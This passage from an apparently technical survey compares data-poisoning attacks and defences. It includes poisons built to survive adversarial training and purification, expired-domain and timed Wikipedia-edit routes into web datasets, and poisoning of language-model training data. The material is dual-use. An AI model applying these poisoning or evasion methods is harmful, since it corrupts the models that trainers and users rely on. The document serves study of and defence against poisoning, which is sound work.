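The defence reduces accuracy by far the most against the last two attacks, which target a network with frozen features and a newly trained last layer, possibly because frozen layers cannot adapt to noisy images. But when Van and colleagues ran friendly noise against the same two attacks, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, so the loss seems to depend on the set-up.

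Much of the defence's success comes from plain random noise. Against gradient matching, uniform random noise of up to 32 levels, with no optimised part, also reduced the attack's success to 0% and left accuracy at 91.61%. The optimised noise helped more when combined with harsher random noise that changes every pixel by the full amount. Accuracy fell to 89.31% with the harsher noise alone, but only to 91.52% when half its strength went to the optimised part.

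A poisoner gains little from knowing the defence. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the Sleeper Agent poison with similar noise already added to the images. Its success rate against the defended network rose from about 22% to 31%, a difference of roughly one standard deviation. The poisoner can anticipate the fixed noise but would have to allow for an enormous number of random patterns.

Random noise should be less effective against a shortcut, because a fixed pattern of 8 levels per pixel moves a CIFAR image 443 levels in the pattern's direction, while random changes of 16 levels per pixel typically move it only 16 levels in that direction. Yet in Van and colleagues' test, friendly noise raised accuracy on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 from 48.62% to 86.76%. On MNIST it raised accuracy only from 74.62% to 77.08%, and on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

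### Camouflage sets

The clearest case of one data change cancelling another is the attack in *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), which exploits laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. The attacker adds two groups of images to the training set, a targeted poison and a camouflage set that cancels it, so the trained model behaves normally. Later, at a convenient moment such as just before an election, the attacker asks the company to delete the camouflage images. When the company retrains the model without them, the poison takes effect.

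The cancellation is exact in one special case. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=\pm1$ and model score $f$, and the loss is linear, $L=-yf$. For every poisoned image, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label. The two losses sum to $-yf+yf=0$ whatever the weights are, so training proceeds as if neither image were there.

Ordinary losses do not cancel like this. With the logistic loss, the slope of the pair's combined loss with respect to the score is

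$$\frac{d}{df}\Big[\log(1+e^{-f})+\log(1+e^{f})\Big]=\tanh(f/2),$$

which is zero only at $f=0$. The two copies together pull the model toward indecision about that image. A trainer could also find them easily by searching for identical pictures with different labels.

Di and colleagues therefore use gradient matching again. They train a model on the clean data plus the poison, take the gradient that would correct its answer for the target image, and perturb correctly labelled images until their average gradient points in the same direction. With poison and camouflage each equal to 0.6% of CIFAR-10, the camouflage worked at least 70% of the time for four networks, including ResNet-18, but about 30% of the time for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. In a simpler test with a linear SVM, it hid every successful poison when pixel changes were limited to 8 levels, and 70% of them when the limit was 16.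 Stronger poison is harder to cancel, even when the camouflage can make equally large changes.

Adding data can neutralise a poison without removing any of it, but these attackers made the poison, know which prediction it is meant to change, and have to correct only that one. A defender who knew as much could delete the poisoned images. Di and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to availability poisoning, where the added images would have to restore predictions on all kinds of inputs.

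A simpler defence against availability poisoning is to add clean images to the training data. Fowl and colleagues showed with mixtures of clean and poisoned images that this restores most of the accuracy, though it does not cancel the poison.

### How close these methods come to inverse poisoning

| | HINT | Friendly noise | Camouflage set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | A clean validation set | A network that has not yet learned the poison | The poison and its target |
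| Change to the data | Noise on selected images | Noise on all images | Extra images |
| Immediate aim | Lower validation loss | Unchanged predictions | One corrected prediction |
| Does it reverse the poison? | Partly | No, it disrupts it | Often, for one prediction |

HINT is the only one of the three defences that aims to improve accuracy in general, as inverse poisoning does. On MNIST, accuracy rose by 14 points even though the helpful noise could change a pixel by only 16 levels, while the poison could change it by 76. The noise was too small to simply subtract the poison from each image, so it must have changed what the network learned from images that were still mostly poisoned.

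Chan-Hon-Tong measured accuracy gains on the same images that had supplied the desired weights, which left open whether the gains would hold on other images. Van and colleagues tested HINT on different images from those used to compute its noise. On unpoisoned data, accuracy fell by 0.22 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 0.43 on MNIST. The MNIST gain is real and removes over a quarter of the errors, though any noise might have helped there. Neither result is close to Chan-Hon-Tong's 17-point gain on CIFAR-10, which supports the suspicion that most of that gain was leakage. The comparison is loose, because HINT had a tenth as many labelled images available and started from a much better network.

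### Rewriting the training data of language models

A recent method related to HINT changes text instead of pixels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, rank a language model's fine-tuning examples by their influence on a chosen behaviour and select 2.5% of the data. They keep the selected questions and replace the answers with ones that show either the behaviour or its opposite.

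They first tried this with abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer. In four models, rewriting the answers in the selected examples shifted abstention in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples in the same way. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, although influence functions are supposed to predict that kind of change. The scores therefore predicted these effects poorly but still helped find examples worth changing. This makes HINT's selection step look more reasonable than Basu and colleagues' results suggest.

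Luo and colleagues then repeated the test with refusals of harmful requests. On one benchmark, the unmodified model scored 0.792. Rewriting the most influential examples to show refusals raised the score to 0.880, while rewriting random examples left it at 0.795. In the harmful direction, the choice of examples hardly mattered on this benchmark, with scores of 0.334 and 0.346. As with the toy average, damaging a model takes less knowledge than improving it. The improved model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. The experiment shows that such edits can steer a model both ways, but it didn't test them as a defence because none of the original data was poisoned.

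The poison in *Phantom Transfer* survived much heavier rewriting, in which another model paraphrased every training example. This is the closest equivalent in text to adding noise to every image. The poison also survived ten other defences that act on the data, and even a trainer who knew exactly how the poisoner had inserted it could not filter it out. *Phantom Transfer* recommends supplementing such defences with audits of the trained model and inspection of its internal workings.

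## Defences that remove poison or limit its effect

A trainer who has no checked images can still defend against poison by teaching the network to ignore small changes, stripping perturbations from the images, discarding suspicious examples, or limiting how much any one example affects the result. The trainer can also check whether anyone has altered the files since they were published. Which defence helps depends mostly on how much of the data the poisoner altered and on the kind of perturbation.

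### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs every image at each step to make it as hard as possible for the current network, then trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\nu_i\|_\infty\le\rho} L\big(F(x_i'+\nu_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i'$ is the image the trainer received, poisoned or not, and $\rho$ limits the trainer's own perturbation. In adversarial training the perturbations keep changing, and the network has to correctly classify everything within $\rho$ of each image. This differs from training on the adversarial poison of Fowl and colleagues, which a network can fit because it is fixed.

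If the poisoner changed each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\rho\ge\varepsilon$, the clean original is one of the images within the trainer's reach, because the trainer's perturbation could undo the poison exactly ($\nu_i=-\delta_i$). The worst loss within reach is therefore at least as high as the loss on the clean image, so a network with a low worst-case loss also has a low loss on the clean images. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved this for any classifier and any source of data in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. The trainer doesn't need to know which images are poisoned or how.

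The guarantee is weak when the worst-case loss is high, as it usually is. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) trained a ResNet-18 this way on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. It classified 85.14% of clean test images correctly but only 51.71% of adversarial ones. A bound at that level guarantees a clean accuracy of only about 52%, so the other 33 percentage points are not guaranteed.

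Tao and colleagues tested the defence by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, each altered by at most 8 levels per pixel. The table gives clean accuracy for three of their poisons. "Friendly" adversarial training is a variant that uses milder perturbations.

| Training method | Unaltered data | Adversarial examples | Perturbations that make images easier | One random pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
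| Ordinary | 94.62% | 15.70% | 61.35% | 10.12% |
| With random noise | 94.26% | 17.32% | 63.36% | 27.56% |
| Adversarial | 85.18% | 84.18% | 86.74% | 84.57% |
| Friendly adversarial | 87.43% | 86.05% | 88.98% | 87.78% |

Random noise of the same size hardly helps, because it seldom points against the poison.

The third poison is relevant to inverse poisoning. Its perturbations make each image easier to classify for a network trained on the clean training set, so they use no information from the test set. Under ordinary training they lowered accuracy by 33 points, so somebody who tried to improve a data set this way, without outside information, would have made it much worse for ordinary training. But with adversarial training, the same perturbations raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over unaltered data, and with another variant of the method they raised it by 0.8 points. This was the only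 poison in the comparison that produced a gain with all three variants.

Tao and colleagues analyse a model that may explain why. Each image in it has one strong feature and many weak ones. In the direction of the correct label, the strong feature averages 1 and each weak feature averages a small number $\eta$. The poisoner can shift every feature by $2\eta$.

- If the poisoner turns the weak features from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, an ordinary classifier learns to use them backwards. In adversarial training, a shift of $2\eta$ can reverse them again, so the best classifier ignores them and relies on the strong feature.
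- If the poisoner enlarges the weak features to $3\eta$, an ordinary classifier relies on them too much. The worst shift in adversarial training brings them back down to $\eta$, their natural size, so the classifier uses them about as much as it should.

On unaltered data, the same shift would change the weak features from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, so the classifier would have to stop using them. That would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data and why perturbations that enlarge weak features restore some of that accuracy.

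Fowl and colleagues compared adversarial training with other defences against their class-targeted poison, again on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Defence | What it does | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.25% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on worst-case changes | 83.01% |
| Differentially private training | Clips gradients and adds noise to them | 24.61% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 15.86% |
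| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the images | 11.94% |
| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one image into another | 10.09% |
| Cutout | Blanks out a patch | 8.11% |
| Random noise | Adds up to 8 levels per pixel | 6.55% |

Differentially private training limits the influence of any single example, a sensible precaution against a few extreme ones. In this setting, however, each example has a small and ordinary influence, and 50,000 of them push the model in the same direction. Methods that mix or cover parts of images leave most of the perturbation in place.

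Even adversarial training leaves the network's accuracy more than 11 percentage points below the 94.56% it would reach on clean data. The drop can be much larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on unpoisoned ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training. Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training.

To use adversarial training, the trainer has to guess what changes the poisoner could make. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with pictures in which a handwritten digit sits above a CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit and the photograph both reveal the class, but ordinary networks learn only the digit. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with the same limit on every pixel, but a VGG-16 trained that way scored 51.6% when the digits were random, about the same as guessing between the two classes. Tao and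 colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, and the score rose to 91.2%. They knew that the digit was the shortcut, but a trainer with poisoned data usually doesn't know where the shortcut is.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) adapt the idea to targeted poisoning and backdoors in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. During training, they make new poison against the current network and add it to the batches. This makes the network less sensitive to that kind of poison, and they report that the defence also withstands attackers who know about it.

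### Poisons built to survive adversarial training

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, changed error-minimising noise so that it keeps the loss low even after the trainer has added worst-case perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_i\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{\|\nu_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\;L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i+\nu_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The poisoner now has to solve three nested problems. To update the noise, the algorithm first finds the trainer's worst perturbation, then adjusts the noise to lower the loss under that perturbation. Fu and colleagues found that random cropping and flipping easily destroyed the effect, so they averaged the calculation over many such transformations.

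They also point out that if $\rho\ge\varepsilon$, the inner maximisation can always set $\nu_i=-\delta_i$, so the noise cannot push the worst-case loss below the loss on the clean image. The poisoner must therefore be able to change pixels by more than the trainer does in adversarial training. The trainer can respond by raising $\rho$, but this lowers accuracy further.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) replaces the worst-case perturbations in the poisoner's calculation with random ones. In a comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on data with this noise reached 32.43% accuracy, compared with 59.12% for the noise of Fu and colleagues. But VGG19 reached 65.03% and 63.54% respectively, so the advantage may depend on the trainer using the same kind of network as the poisoner.

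Wang, Wang and Wang computed the poison on an adversarially trained surrogate, because an adversarially trained network relies on features that small perturbations can't change. They also pushed every image of a class toward the same wrong class, because choosing a random or especially confusing class for each image did not work. A network adversarially trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images had an accuracy of 56.52% on clean images and only 0.57% on adversarial examples.

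The new poison could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels, an eighth of the full range and four times the usual limit. The proof for adversarial training does not cover such a poison unless the trainer allows equally large changes. Older poisons with the same limit left accuracy at 73.42% and 78.83%, so the size of the changes does not fully explain the result. On photographs of house numbers, though, error-minimising noise did more damage than the new poison, leaving accuracy at 58.54% rather than 63.88%.

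### Compression, augmentation and purification

The trainer can also try to remove a perturbation instead of training the network to ignore it. JPEG compression does this surprisingly well. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, which range from uniform brightness to fine checks. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for finer patterns.

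A perturbation of 8 levels per pixel can change the strength of any one pattern by at most $8\sqrt{64}=64$. At a quality setting of 10 out of 100, the rounding steps for the finest patterns are above 200. Photographs contain little of these patterns, so a strength of 64 normally rounds to zero and the perturbation disappears. A uniform change of brightness is much harder to remove. The step for a block's average brightness is only about 80. Blocks differ so much in brightness that adding 64 moves four in five of them up by a whole step, and across many images the added brightness remains after rounding.

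Other methods remove other kinds of perturbation.

- Converting images to greyscale removes anything that lies in the differences between colours.
- Orthogonal projection, proposed by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images and removes from every image the directions that the classifier uses.
- Strong augmentation distorts the images or shuffles their colour channels, differently each time the network sees them. A method called UEraser tries several distortions and trains on the one with the highest loss.
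- Purification adds noise to drown the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to rebuild a natural-looking picture. The trainer needs a diffusion model that has learned from clean images.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against thirteen poisons. The table shows some of the clean accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The "Class filter" poison applies a different filter to the images of each class, and "Noise and tint" is their own poison.

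| Defence | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial examples | Autoregressive noise | One-pixel shortcut | Class filter | Noise and tint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 31% | 12% | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| Adversarial training | 70% | 83% | 84% | 40% | 49% | 25% |
| JPEG | 79% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 43% | 29% |
| Greyscale | 89% | 21% | 39% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Orthogonal projection | 64% | 46% | 29% | 89% | 29% | 13% |
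| Strong augmentation | 82% | 66% | 46% | 47% | 41% | 20% |
| Diffusion purification | 82% | 86% | 87% | 61% | 34% | 57% |
| Random matrix transformations | 19% | 78% | 34% | 79% | 72% | 19% |

How a poison works mostly explains which defences stop it. Orthogonal projection removes the one-pixel shortcut, which a linear classifier can easily find, but fails on autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier cannot fit. Adversarial training works poorly against the one-pixel shortcut because the poison changes that pixel by far more than the perturbation limit used in training. Random matrix transformations, which were designed to counter filters, are the only defence here that works well against the class filter.

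JPEG compression is the safest single defence against older poisons. It gave between 78.9% and 81.6% accuracy against eleven of the twelve in the full comparison. This narrow range suggests that the remaining loss of accuracy comes from the detail that compression removes from the images. Diffusion purification keeps more of that detail and is usually a few points more accurate.

The tint in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' poison survives JPEG for the reason given above, and their fine-grained noise survives greyscale conversion. No single defence restored accuracy to 60%. But a tint shifts the average of each colour channel, and a trainer can remove it by setting those averages to the same value in every image. Combined with JPEG, this normalisation raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 67.97%, compared with 28.88% for JPEG alone. A poisoner who combines two perturbations thus makes the trainer combine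 two defences, but the trainer can choose them after the poisoned images are published.

### Searching for the right distortion

A trainer who does not know which poison was used might search for distortions that disrupt it. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) uses gradients to search for them.

1. Train a surrogate on the poisoned images until its loss is close to zero. It now relies on the shortcut.
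2. Freeze it, and look for combinations of up to 18 ordinary image operations (such as shearing, blurring and changes of colour) that raise its loss the most. A penalty keeps the distorted image close to the original.
3. Train the real network on distorted images. For the first 50 of 200 passes, distort each image several times and use the version with the highest loss. After that, distort it once.

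The reasoning is that a distortion that suddenly makes the surrogate fail has probably destroyed the shortcut. Operations like shearing have no useful gradient in the ordinary sense, so the search uses an approximation.

Dang and colleagues compared this gradient search with random sampling from the same operations. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, ResNet-18 reached 80.0% accuracy with the search and 77.29% with random sampling. The advantage does not seem robust, because ResNet-50 reached 83.09% with the search and 83.21% with random sampling. UEraser, which uses three hand-picked operations and no search, reached 83.88% with ResNet-18.

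The distortions also transferred poorly to some other poisons. When Dang and colleagues reused the distortions found for error-minimising noise, accuracy on autoregressive noise was 22.10%, compared with 48.01% for random sampling. On the neural tangent attack it was 54.95%, compared with 80.28%. A new search on the neural tangent images raised accuracy to 85.88%, so the method can work if the trainer repeats the search for each poison. UEraser did better on both poisons, with 89.36% and 90.21%.

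UEraser's results on autoregressive noise conflict with those of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who measured 46% for what appears to be the same method. They trained for 80 passes instead of 200, which may explain much of the gap. Distortion only slows the network's learning of a shortcut, and the network then needs time to learn the real features from images that look different at every pass. Dang and colleagues report that applying the operations in a poor order lowered UEraser's accuracy on error-minimising noise to 69.24%.

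### Filtering out suspicious examples

When a stranger has added a few examples to otherwise clean data, the natural response is to find them and throw them away. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021), in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, first released in 2018, describe five filters. Each gives every training example a score and discards the most unusual ones in each class. The score can be

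- the distance from the average of the example's class,
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages,
- the loss under a model trained on all the data,
- the part of the example that the main directions of variation in the data don't explain, or
- the distance to the fifth-nearest other example.

These filters stopped all the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which were designed to look normal. The researchers then designed new attacks to look normal. Even with the filters in place, adding 3% poison raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on a spam-filtering task and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

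Some filters are sensitive to a handful of points, so a poisoner can evade them by placing the poison in clusters. A poisoned example with at least five identical copies has a fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero, however far it lies from the clean data. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering does not weaken attacks on two-class SVMs or logistic regression, where poison at two distinct points, one per class, can achieve as much as poison at any larger number of points.

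A few poisoned points barely change other filters, such as those based on distance from the class average. Against these, the poisoner treats the filter's threshold as a constraint and looks for the most harmful examples that satisfy it. To avoid simulating training each time, two of the three attacks first choose "decoy" parameters, which have a high test error but a low training error. These serve the same purpose as the desired weights in the return favor algorithm. The poisoner then finds examples that lead training to the decoy parameters and have a low loss there, so a filter that discards high-loss examples keeps them.

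The attacker in these tests knew the test set, the clean data and the training method, although Koh and colleagues report that strong attacks are possible without the test set. All the models were linear. Poison that has to look like a real photograph usually does much less harm to a deep network, so filters may be more useful there than they were in these tests.

Filters of this kind fail completely when the poisoner has altered every example. They look for departures from what is normal, but the whole data set is now poisoned and sets the standard. Suppose the poisoner adds one pattern $q$ to every image in a class. The class average $\mu$ moves by $q$ as well, and the distance of each image from it is

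$$\|(x+q)-(\mu+q)\|=\|x-\mu\|,$$

exactly what it was before. Distances between images of the same class don't change either. The loss gives no warning, because networks fit poisoned images almost perfectly. And as Tao and colleagues note, a filter that somehow recognised every poisoned example would leave the trainer with nothing to train on.

Fowl and colleagues found that networks trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images did about as well as networks trained on the clean images alone. A filter could look for perturbed images by finding examples that the network learns suspiciously fast, but discarding them would therefore improve the network little.

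### Voting with a guarantee

Most of the defences described so far fail against a poison designed to defeat them. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction would stay the same under any poisoning up to a certain size. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one by dividing the training data into many parts, training a separate network on each, and having the networks vote on each test image. Which part an example goes to depends only on its content, so adding or removing one example changes one part and at most one network.

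Suppose there are 250 parts, and 150 networks vote "ship", 60 vote "frog" and 40 vote for other classes. A poisoner who corrupts 44 parts can, at worst, turn 44 votes for "ship" into votes for "frog". The result is then 106 to 104, and "ship" still wins. With 45 corrupted parts it could be 105 to 105, and the outcome would depend on how the trainer breaks ties. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction survives any

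$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

corrupted parts, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. It makes no difference how cleverly the poisoner chose the examples or what they look like.

Altering an image counts as removing one and adding another, because the altered image may end up in a different part. A guarantee that tolerates 44 corrupted parts therefore covers 44 added images but only 22 altered ones. No guarantee can cover corruption of more than half the parts, so a poisoner who alters all 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 is far outside any guarantee. Every part would be corrupted, and all 250 votes would probably be wrong because each network would learn the same shortcut.

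The guarantees are small even for the attacks they cover. In the table, "certified" means the number of changes for which the vote provably stays correct on at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Number of parts | Accuracy | Certified additions or removals | Accuracy when images are trusted | Certified label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 90.33% | 124 |
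| 1,000 | 44.52% | none | 89.02% | 392 |

Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes but leaves fewer images for each network. If the poisoner can change only labels, the trainer can first learn features from all the images without their labels, so each network stays accurate with very few labels. That advantage disappears if the poisoner alters the pixels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger guarantees by dividing the data more finely and using each piece in several networks. There may not be much more to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ examples to learn, no method trained on $N$ examples can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If learning CIFAR-10 took 1,000 of its 50,000 training images, the limit would be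 on the order of 50. If the conjecture holds, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

The voting proof assumes that a single poisoned example can flip a network's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label changes each network can withstand. Suppose ten networks vote 7 to 3 and the runner-up would win a tie, so two changed votes would change the result. The voting proof certifies one label change. If each vote takes 50 label changes to flip, the new proof certifies 99. On CIFAR-10, their calculation with ten parts certified up to 26.5% more label changes for the median test image than the voting proof with 1,000 parts.

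Those results apply to infinitely wide networks, whose training follows the neural tangent kernel formula, and they cover only label poisoning. Mohgaonkar and colleagues build on two certificates from 2025 for single networks. One is exact but too slow for more than a few hundred training examples. The other tracks how far the weights could move during training, but its bounds often become useless after a few steps.

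Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, extend voting to networks that classify items by their links to one another. Such data often have few labels. Splitting one data set into 281 parts would leave about four labelled items in each, too few to cover all seven classes. The networks therefore fill in missing labels and links with their own predictions before the final training.

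A certificate for one prediction allows for a poisoner who aims all the poison at a single test image. In availability poisoning, the poisoner wants to lower accuracy in general, so the same poison has to damage many predictions. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) includes a collective certificate for this case, which bounds how many of a group of test predictions one set of poisoned examples can change. The paper applies voting to language models by treating the next token as the class.

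None of these certificates covers a faint change to every image. Levine and Feizi mention one that in principle does, by Weber and colleagues, which limits the total length of the distortion over the whole training set. With 13,007 images of handwritten digits, its largest certificate was about 2, where changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1. Changing all 784 pixels of every image by 8 levels gives

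$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{784\times 13{,}007}\approx 100,$$

fifty times as much. The bound behind adversarial training is therefore the most relevant guarantee against adversarial poisoning, although it concerns average loss and not individual predictions.

### Integrity checks

A trainer can sometimes rule out poisoning without looking at what the images contain. A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing one pixel by one brightness level gives a completely different string. If the publisher of a data set lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a private key, anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the signature. A mismatch shows that somebody has altered a file since the publisher signed the list. Nobody can practically make an altered file with the same hash, so the check detects invisible perturbations of any design, and inverse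 poisoning just as well.

If the trainer keeps a trusted copy of the data where the poisoner can't reach it, they can subtract it from the training data to see which images changed and by how much, then restore the originals.

Hashes are less practical for images from the web. Large datasets are often lists of web addresses, and the image at an address can change after the list is published. The publisher can include a hash for each image, but websites also resize and recompress images for harmless reasons, so a trainer who rejects every mismatch will lose many good images.

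Neither check detects poison that was in the data from the start. A signature proves who published a file and that it has not changed since, so a poisoned picture passes if the poisoner supplied it before the publisher computed the hash. Photographs that an owner perturbs before posting also pass, because the perturbed version is the only one ever made public and its hash is correct.

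## What poisoning, inverse poisoning and the defences cost

Poisoning all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes anywhere from a few seconds to a week of computing, and the slower methods are not reliably stronger. A lack of computing power seldom stops a poisoner. For anyone who doesn't own the data, getting poison into enough of it is much harder than computing the poison.

### Counting gradients

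A convenient unit of work is one trip of one image forward and backward through a network, which gives one gradient. The return favor algorithm needs one gradient per image per pass, so it takes 50,000 for one pass over CIFAR-10 and 150,000 for three. Fowl and colleagues take 250 steps for each image:

$$50{,}000\times 250=12{,}500{,}000.$$

That is 250 times the work of a single return favor pass, and about as much as training three networks for 80 passes each.

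These counts exclude the training that produces the weights the poisoner needs first. The return favor algorithm needs one SVM trained on the test set, which is quick. Fowl and colleagues' method needs a fully trained surrogate, which adds a few million gradients.

Van and colleagues report that ordinary training of a ResNet-18 took 1,600 seconds for 80 passes, or 20 seconds per pass, which allows a rough conversion of gradient counts into time. At that speed, a return favor pass through a ResNet-18 would take 20 seconds and the 250-step search nearly an hour and a half. But *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports a measured time of 40,140 seconds, or about 11 hours, for the class-targeted version on a different graphics card. Some of the difference may come from the simulated cropping and flipping that Fowl and colleagues build into the search, and some from the software, so gradient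 counts are better for comparing methods than for predicting hours.

Error-minimising noise takes no fixed amount of computation, because the poisoner keeps retraining the surrogate until it fits the images. In the same comparison it took 1,650 seconds, about as long as Van and colleagues' ordinary training run. Fowl and colleagues point out that the poisoner also needs the whole training set at once. With their own method, a social media company can train one surrogate, freeze it, and perturb each new photograph as it arrives.

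DeepConfuse, the auto-encoder method from *Learning to Confuse*, is the slowest of the methods that poison a whole data set. Fowl and colleagues report that it takes 5 to 7 days on one graphics processor, even for simple data sets. It left a ResNet-18 with 31.10% accuracy, while their own poison left it with 6.25%.

### Cheap poisons and robust poisons

The two fastest methods, Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise (2.5 seconds) and the linear surrogate of *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (41 seconds), still do more damage than error-minimising noise. The linear surrogate's noise also survives moderate JPEG compression better than adversarial examples, which take 11 hours longer to generate. At a quality setting of 50, a network trained on the compressed images reached 50.87% accuracy with the linear surrogate's noise and 78.69% with adversarial examples.

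Other methods do use the extra time to withstand defences. Fu and colleagues' noise, which is designed to withstand adversarial training, takes about 15 hours to generate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues need 0.35 hours for their fine-grained noise and 0.96 hours for the tint. Training the five surrogates adds about half an hour if they are snapshots of one training run and 1.4 hours if they are separate runs. The method that Zhu, Miao and colleagues derived from mutual information takes about 3.6 hours on CIFAR-10 and 45 hours on a subset of ImageNet.

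Even with larger photographs, these times are manageable for a company. Generating Wang, Zhang and colleagues' fine-grained noise took about a quarter of a second per ImageNet picture, so a million pictures would take 68 hours on the same hardware. Computing the tint takes additional time, but the owner does it only once per class.

### Equal computing, unequal knowledge

In Chan-Hon-Tong's 2018 experiment, poisoning and inverse poisoning took the same amount of computation because they differed only in the sign of the desired weights. Both also required the labelled test set and a copy of the trainer's frozen network.

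Later poisoning attacks have worked without the test set, and those that use synthetic noise need only the labels and the image size. Attackers need so little information because any one of many different wrong associations will ruin a classifier.

Helping a model requires knowing which associations are right for new images, and the training set alone is a poor source for that, especially if it may be poisoned. When Tao and colleagues used the training set to make images easier to classify, ordinary training on those images gave much lower accuracy.

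HINT uses 1,000 checked images, equal in number to about 2% of the training set. Checking a thousand pictures of ships and frogs is easy, but checking a thousand medical scans would take up a specialist's time.

### The price of getting poison in

Unlike a data owner, who already has the images, a stranger has to get poison into a collection that somebody else is putting together. For images from the web, this used to be cheap. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied data sets that consist of web addresses and captions. When the registration of a domain name lapses, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60 a year, or about a seventh of a cent per picture, a buyer could control about 41,000 pictures, which is 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M.

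With $1,000, a poisoner could have bought expired domains hosting at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity photographs. A larger budget could have bought more, but all the expired domains together hosted only 0.71% of LAION-400M and 4.51% of FaceScrub.

These shares are large enough for targeted poisoning. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack that replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, but left the captions unchanged. The attack made a model misclassify a chosen picture as the attacker intended in 60% of trials.

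Buying expired domains would give an attacker control of far too little of a dataset for the availability poisons above to work. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tested eight of these poisons with a tenth of CIFAR-10 perturbed, and accuracy stayed between 91.48% and 92.96%, about the same as with clean data. Someone who bought every expired domain in LAION-400M would control less than 1% of the dataset.

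Poison designed for small shares of the training data does more damage but takes a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues' generator network lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.5 points with 3% poison, using about 1,300 processor-hours. Gradient cancelling does more damage at that share if the images don't have to look natural. The new owner of an expired domain can serve such images, but only the three old face collections in the study had at least 3% of their pictures on expired domains.

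Text can be even cheaper to poison, because anyone can edit Wikipedia for free. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but many language models are trained on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes on the 1st and 20th of each month. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict to the minute when the snapshot will reach a given article and edit the article just before, so that the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

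Some of these routes have since become harder to exploit. Six of the ten data sets in the original study have adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, and the most popular download program can now verify hashes. But three large collections published after the study first appeared did not include integrity checks.

A hash does not help if the poison was already on the page when the crawler first visited. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on somebody else's web page would end up in a language model's training data. They simulated the comments instead of posting any. Of about 182,000 pages from a recent web crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. Converting the pages to plain text preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the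 filters for language and quality. The overall chance is

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or 0.13% for a page picked at random.

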